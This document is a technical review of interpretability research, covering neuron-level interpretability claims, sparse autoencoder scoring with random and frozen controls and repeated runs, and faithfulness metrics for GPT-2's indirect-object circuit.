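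So the model depends mostly on a neuron's strongest activations, which helps in deciding which activations to explain. But the test can't establish that a neuron has only one job, because a neuron that responded equally strongly to Colorado and to cheese would also pass.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. In one of several checks, a judge model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still separate most passages that activate it from random ones. Testing with passages about Utah and Nevada would show that the description is too broad, providing the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. A neuron with two jobs can also score high if its description mentions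 both.

Simulation is a stricter check. The researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, these values recovered 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible substitute could recover. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible substitute could recover 0.008 of that, the description would recover about 0.006. This measure weights each error in the description by how much it affects the model's loss. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore successfully predicted responses to unfamiliar text, although this tests only one way of activating each neuron.

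*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire publications, points out that all such results depend on the text used. A neuron may look simple in ordinary prose and behave differently elsewhere, just as mercury and air thermometers agree between 0 and 100 degrees but diverge beyond that range. The post proposes testing on gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, and odd tokens known to make models malfunction. People who want interpretability for safety care most about behaviour that nobody has anticipated, so these inputs matter more than their rarity suggests.

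### Defining a neuron by what it adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at a neuron's output instead of what makes it fire. Each neuron multiplies its activation a by a vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The activation changes from token to token, but w is fixed once training ends.

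One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs. It is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, however, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An existing automated description, written from the texts that activate the neuron, does not mention the name.

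Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of this simplicity follows from the definition, because a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its fixed vector w. It cannot add one vector for cats and an unrelated one for cars. But w itself could still mix unrelated concepts, and the low figure suggests that it rarely does.

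The figure depends on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates vectors inside a model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text corrupt the average used to build the lens. The lens is also linear, so it ranks words in the same order however long the vector is, while the model itself may treat short and long vectors differently. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. This shows that one direction need not have one meaning, but it does not show that ordinary neurons have several effects, because he trained the vector to have them. The objection is weaker against Shone and Dunlap, because they also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs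 to other layers.

Even on their account, a neuron can have one job without storing one fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Researchers also preferred SAE latents because circuits built from neurons seemed far too large to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of the difference in size between neuron and SAE circuits came from how the circuits were measured. They used a simple grammatical task in which Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activations.

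Earlier comparisons had used a layer's outputs, which mix its neurons' contributions. Those outputs are not neurons, and the architecture gives their coordinates no special status. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits shrank about a hundredfold. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Some of the evidence against neurons had therefore come from measuring layer outputs instead. Success on this task doesn't show what the same 200 neurons do in other texts.

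A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model holds more widely. They tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose by a factor of about 36 × 21.5/37.9, or 20. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no router:

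| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron were "clean", someone who wanted to explain one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model might have to consider 286,000 of them. But these counts do not show that any neuron has several jobs. Cammarata expects neurons to become more specific as networks grow, and a model with more specific neurons might well use more of them at a time.

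The group also questioned whether expert neurons are as selective as they appear. Such a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router sends mostly punctuation, the neuron will look like a punctuation specialist whatever its weights do. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They did find a smaller discrepancy for that model. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8%.

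### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 come from different models, different instruments and different ideas of what counts as one job, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers had badly misjudged neurons.

How easy neurons are to interpret depends partly on the model, at least for image models. Cammarata changed InceptionV1's architecture to help its deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He then found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none. Better tools account for part of that improvement, but when he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still hard to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons in AlexNet, an older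 network, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and people found them easier to understand. That comparison matters for newer networks too, because their neurons could be easy to interpret but still harder to interpret than some other unit.

Instruments changed the verdict even where the network stayed the same, as with the cat-and-car neuron and the circuits for "are" and "is". The criterion changed as well:

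| Work | What counts in a neuron's favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A person can form a confident hypothesis about it | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Each pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | One mode, or one that dominates its causal effect | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | It does not add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% of sampled cases or more |

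For language models, these three changes happened together, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed. Rating Qwen3-32B's neurons on Anthropic's 14-point scale would help, as would applying the 2026 methods to the 2023 one-layer model.

### Facts and definitions

Several of the disagreements are factual, such as whether later neurons recover the car signal from the dog neurons. Further experiments can show how much the router contributes in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and whether descriptions still predict activations on gibberish. On 28 November inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. The labellers will have to decide whether Titanic and steam engines count as one thing, so the result will depend partly on the instructions they are given.

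Whether superposition exists is also a factual question, but finding that each neuron has one job would not settle it for the whole network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and all of them add to a stream only 4,096 numbers wide. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and researchers who study directions in the stream would still have to separate overlapping features.

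No experiment will settle whether a neuron's job is what activates it or what it adds to the model's output. Researchers could agree on every measurement of the neuron that promotes "John" and still disagree about how many jobs it has. The better count depends on the use. Someone monitoring that neuron for signs of password cracking would get false alarms from Bible readers, but someone who wanted the model to write "John" more often could treat it as having one job.

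Practical results so far fit the idea that neurons are tidier in what they add than in what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although the labelled examples alone might explain the classifiers' advantage.

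## Sparse autoencoder features: scores, random controls and repeated runs

Unlike neurons, SAE latents are not part of the network itself, so a latent may not correspond to anything the network uses. Researchers score latents in several ways, and they have begun to check those scores by computing them on random controls, where there should be little to find, and by training the same SAE more than once.

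### The training objective

At each position in a text, an SAE takes the network's activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The W and b terms are learned numbers. The list z holds one activation for each latent, and most of them are zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent. To get the reconstruction x̂, the SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results, along with the constant b₂. Training minimises the average of

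‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the latents' activations, so more active latents or larger activations raise the loss. λ sets the weight of the second term. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

Neither term depends on what a latent means. Researchers hope to get meaningful latents anyway because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, the network's own feature directions might also be the ones that reconstruct its activations with the lowest loss. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians who study this kind of problem already knew that a good reconstruction need not recover the original directions.

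### Absorption and splitting

The loss can even favour the less meaningful of two dictionaries. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for everything else specific to the word "short". Its activation vector for "short" is the sum of one unit along each direction. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs "short" perfectly with two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Another SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and a latent that points diagonally between the two directions. It also reconstructs "short" perfectly, but uses only the diagonal latent, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second SAE, in which the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

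Researchers call this absorption. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain it with the same pair of concepts in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. They warn that a latent could fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the latent would never notice the missing 5%.

In splitting, several latents divide up what seems to be one concept. An SAE might have one latent for words that start with a small s and another for words that start with a capital S. If 80% of the S words in a text have a small s, the first latent alone finds 80% of them with no false alarms. Its recall is then 0.8 and its precision is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. Adding the second latent raises the F1 score to 1. Karvonen and colleagues count a split whenever another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

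Researchers measure absorption by training a probe to recognise a word's first letter and treating the probe's direction as the correct one. They then look for words that the probe gets right but the main latents miss, while another latent that points partly in the probe's direction is active. It is easy to check whether a word starts with S, but harder to check whether the network represents this along the probe's direction, so this test of the autoencoder depends on trusting the probe.

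A larger dictionary can both split and combine units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others could replace latents it already had. They also trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", much as "red egg" in the picture network splits into a colour and a shape. Enlarging the dictionary therefore does not lead steadily towards the smallest units.

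### The usual scores

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Researchers usually use automated descriptions to score how interpretable latents are, as they do for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues showed a model up to 15 passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent, when half of them did. The score was the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

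A low score may result from a poor description rather than from the latent itself. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, therefore leave descriptions out. They show a judge four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask which is the odd one out. On 105 latents from a small language model, people chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents. A language model's scores ranked the latents much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports using models as judges, at least for this task.

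Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents are enough to predict a known concept. For sentiment, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative texts, then measure how well it alone predicts a text's sentiment.

The remaining scores depend on changing the latents. In one editing test, researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They want the model to say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Steering is a simpler test in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations and check whether the model writes fluently about the corresponding concept while still following instructions.

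Karvonen and colleagues ran eight kinds of tests on more than 200 SAEs. They chose not to combine the results into one score, because the best SAE depended on the task. The standard ReLU design first seemed to show less absorption than others, but it showed the most after they improved its training. They think the early ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents never activated.

### A dead salmon and a random network

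In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small blocks of the brain separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 blocks and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will look significant by chance.

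*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same kind of check for neural networks. In this null control, a researcher runs the whole analysis where the target should be absent, for example on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The paper demonstrates it on 300 sentences from film reviews, using a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the network's activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such weak correlations. The harder cases are results far better than chance but no better than those from the same analysis on a random network.

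In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and on ordinary trained ones, and found that the automated interpretability scores were similar for both. Karvonen and colleagues later ran a version of this random-weights control on Pythia-1B, an open language model. On most of their measures, the SAEs for the trained model scored significantly higher than those for the random one, though they caution that most of these measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. Whether SAEs pass the control seems to depend on which score researchers use.

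A random network can have interpretable latents because its weights turn each word into an arbitrary list of numbers that is the same every time. An SAE could learn the direction for "coffee", and the description "the word coffee" would then correctly predict when that latent fires. Defenders of SAEs can fairly say that the latent captures a real pattern that comes from the text. But if a random network yields a coffee latent as good as the trained network's, the trained network's latent is no evidence that training taught it anything about coffee.

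The choice of control therefore depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls besides a fully random network, such as a network with a single block of layers reset or one partway through training. If a latent looks just as good after a researcher resets the block that supposedly computes it, the claim about that block is wrong, even if the latent reflects something the rest of the network learned.

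### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they gave the latents random directions and never let training change them, so the SAE could learn only when to activate each latent. In another, they froze the encoder, W₁, so random numbers largely determined which inputs activated each latent, and the SAE learned only thresholds and directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the latents' directions could change a little. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

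They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with 73,728 latents each. The results below are for SAEs with 160 or more active latents per position:

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
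| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs come closest to the ordinary ones, but they are much less random than their name suggests, because their latents can still learn a lot. Gemma-2-2B's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, which is far beyond chance.

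A stricter control freezes the directions completely. Compared with this control, learning the directions clearly improves reconstruction and editing scores. It makes no difference to sparse-probing scores, probably because tens of thousands of latents will include some that happen to correlate with almost any concept. A good sparse-probing score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. Even this control is not fully random, since the SAE still learns when to activate each latent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgement on SAEs.

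Their other experiment used artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which enforces the limit of 20 separately for every data point, recovered 99.9%.

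Real concepts differ greatly in how often they occur, so the team also made some features much rarer than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. Features in a real network may be less crowded, or may not be directions at all, so these percentages do not carry over to real networks. But the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild its data fairly well and still miss most of the features that generated it, even when the hypothesis behind SAEs is true by construction.

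### Training the same SAE twice

The equivalent of Regnault's comparability test is to train two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and compare their latents. In an earlier paper, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents in SAEs for Llama-3-8B had a match in another run.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think much better agreement is possible. They pair each latent in one SAE with one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. For TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the group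 of pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for the group with the least similar.

The 0.80 and the 30% measure different things, because one is an average similarity and the other is the share of latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical user will get.

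Agreement between runs would show only that the method is reliable. Two SAEs with the same frozen random directions would agree perfectly, and two ordinary SAEs could both absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short". Disagreement doesn't show that the latents are wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets, the SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. Each SAE matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. With more latents than features, each run could learn a different set of good matches.

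Some researchers conclude that SAEs offer useful ways of breaking up activations rather than the one correct set of parts. This defence is reasonable if different dictionaries work equally well for the purpose at hand. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) give it some support. They found that individual latents often fail to recur between runs, but that the larger subspaces they cover mostly do, and that the stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. But someone who accepts this defence cannot treat an individual latent from one run as a discovery about the network.

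This defence does not cover all the disagreement between runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan found that in several models, the latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions were less stable than latents chosen at random, although we would expect them to be the most stable. In the five most affected models, on average between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run. Of 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had none.

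They traced this to a few enormous activation values that early layers produce in many language models. Because of these values, most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the point (10, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 10, or two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25, whose vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, and training a TopK SAE with latents to spare favors neither, so different runs use different sets. If a researcher then removes one of the two slanted latents, its partner's vertical part no longer cancels and the model's predictions get worse, so the latent looks important because of how that run happened to divide the reconstruction among latents.

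The same direction inflates explained variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. To correct for this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share stayed between 44 and 68%, so the direction explains only part of the disagreement between runs.

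### Whether the scores agree with one another

A latent's description can be wrong because the latent doesn't activate on some cases that the description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by showing a language model passages that activate a latent, asking it to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new passages activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents, they examined 1,347 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

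Most well-described latents scored well, but about 6% scored badly. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would have this effect, since larger dictionaries have more specific latents to take over from general ones. These figures cover only fairly common latents that also respond to short extracts, so Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the latents they sampled in the largest SAEs.

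A description can also be wrong because the latent fires on text the description does not cover. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports one accurate description and one that failed in this way, both for latents in Llama 3.1. One latent, with the automated description "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. A latent in a later layer, described as "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed this latent and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before.

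The second latent has a consistent role in the model, but its label is wrong. As with the Colorado neuron, exposing the error requires testing near misses, such as "coffin" or "coffer", rather than random passages. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so the paper shows that such errors happen but not how often.

Interpretability scores are a weak guide to which SAE will be best for steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each for interpretability and for steering. The more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relation (the rank correlation was 0.298). The relation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active latents and disappeared for those with several hundred. It also disappeared when the team steered only with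 the latents that changed the model's predictions most.

The scores researchers use to pick out individual latents have a similar weakness. They usually reflect how closely a latent's activation follows some behaviour across many texts, which need not predict what happens when someone changes the latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why. Suppose two activations are always equal in ordinary text and the model's output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. More ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two activations never differ there.

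In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each latent's relation with the output and used it to predict the effect of steering. The line typically predicted an effect about 20 to 35 times as large as the one they calculated from the model's gradients, and the gradient calculation closely matched the results of small steering changes. The gradients also correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the straight line. Some of that gap arises because the line used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for a latent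 that never fires there, which Guo and colleagues counted as an error.

Averages over a whole dictionary can hide problems in the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sorted their latents by dominance, the share of total activation that each one accounts for. A language model read a latent's description and tried to rank three passages by how strongly they activated that latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest, whereas random guessing would succeed one time in six. The gap between the two groups is real but small, and it did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs.

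Zhang and Wang found a larger difference in redundancy. The dominant latents had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent. In one SAE, a latent that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose" have similar directions. They almost never fire together, but adding either direction makes the model more likely to write the same word. As with the "John" neuron, the number of units we count depends on whether we judge them by what activates them or by what they add.

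### SAEs as discovery tools

A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe. An SAE returns thousands of candidates without anyone having to think of them first, and many of its supporters value it mainly for this. Finding candidates is less demanding than listing a network's true parts. If a researcher tests each interesting latent separately before relying on it, a bad one wastes time but does not lead to a false conclusion. Guo and colleagues also think discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates.

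SAEs have done fairly well in a case where researchers already knew what to look for. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested them on sentences in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives something. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on the two names and their order. Makelov and colleagues used labelled sentences to calculate a direction for each name and each order, then compared these directions with SAE latents. Some SAEs trained on such sentences, without labels, let the researchers edit the names and order inside the model about as well as the labelled directions did. This is good evidence that SAEs can find variables a model uses, although training on sentences built around those variables made them easier to find.

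The main weakness of SAEs as discovery tools is that they tend to miss rare features. In the artificial data, they recovered mostly the common features, and in Pythia-160M the rarest latents agreed least between runs. Tian and colleagues had to leave rare latents out of their test. SAEs are therefore likely to be least reliable when a researcher is looking for a dangerous behaviour that a model seldom shows. Failing to find a latent for deception is not evidence that the model does not represent deception.

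The tests a latent has passed determine what a researcher can do with it or claim about it. If its description still predicts its activations on paraphrases and near misses, a researcher can use the latent to find similar text. If changing the latent changes the output as expected, the researcher can rely on that intervention in similar contexts. Both results are possible even if the latent is not one of the network's own units. SAEs can do well on explained variance, sparse probing and average interpretability without finding the right directions, so these scores cannot show that a latent is one of the network's own units or that the number of latents is the number of features. Whether SAEs are more useful in practice than simpler tools is a separate question, which Google DeepMind has tested on specific tasks.

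## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: what a faithfulness score measures

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject in 99.3% of sentences of this kind. Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit to explain how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). By 2024 it was the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers have scored it in many ways, with conflicting results.

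### Twenty-six heads

The circuit consists of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as part of the circuit and sorted them into seven types. Together, these heads find the name that occurs twice, exclude it and output the other name.

| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
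| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Detect the same repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Pass this on to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to |
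| Backup name movers | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the circuit's preference for the right name unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads had started to copy names instead.

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from the heads' weights rather than from ablation. For many names, the team multiplied the name's internal vector by each name mover's weights to see what the head would output if it attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

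### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Before a language model picks the next word, it gives every candidate a number called a logit. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

d = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The odds of "Mary" over "John" are e to the power d. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 therefore corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

Let M be the whole model and C a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over many sentences when the heads in C run normally and all the others are ablated. A circuit is faithful if the gap

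|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87%.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that the model uses. In the earlier example of two components, A and B, that do the same job, a circuit of A alone would be faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked whether a circuit is complete, meaning that for every set K of heads in the circuit,

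|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. If C contains only A, and K is also A, then the circuit has nothing left while the model still has B, so the difference is large. The third criterion, minimality, guards against useless heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. In the circuit that contains both A and B, removing A changes nothing until B is gone as well, which is why the definition allows researchers to remove K first.

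All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. The circuit did worse on completeness. Random sets and whole types of heads gave small differences, but a search that built up K one head at a time found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's preference for the right name. These sets mixed several types of heads, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

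They also scored a cruder circuit, without the backups and the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it came closer to the full model than the 26 heads did. Only the tests of completeness with random sets and whole types showed that it was the worse account. (Some later papers use "completeness" differently. For Arora and colleagues, a circuit is complete if ablating it harms the model as much as ablating everything.)

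### Zeros, averages and other sentences

Researchers have to choose what replaces an ablated head's output. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and a researcher tests one circuit in three ways. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| What replaces the outputs of the other heads | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 = 25% |
| Averages over many sentences with three different names | 3.4 | 3.4 / 4.0 = 85% |
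| Activations from one sentence with three different names | 2.6 | 2.6 / 4.0 = 65% |

One of the ablated heads might signal in every sentence that a name comes next. Setting that head's output to zero would delete the signal and make the circuit perform worse. Replacing the output with its average over many sentences would keep the signal, which is the same in every sentence, and remove only the information about which name to output. Using the head's output from a single other sentence would also keep the signal, but it would bring in information about that sentence's names, which can disrupt the heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences that each contain three different names. They considered zero an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a head's usual output.

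Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed how much such choices matter. They compared seven well-known papers on circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, replacing activations with ones from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores also fell when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence, including the positions where the circuit is supposed to work. When they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, and kept to the circuit's own positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. This last version is closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed.

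The score also depends on how results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3, or 100%. Averaging the scores for each sentence, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second. With the first method, a circuit can score 100% without matching the model on any sentence. For the real circuit, scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise because the calculation divides by the model's logit difference, which is sometimes close to zero.

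If a single correct circuit existed, these results might only mean that some procedures measure it badly. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The transformer reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries information that the program uses only for the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroy that information, but not if they are replaced with activations from another input, which leave it unchanged.

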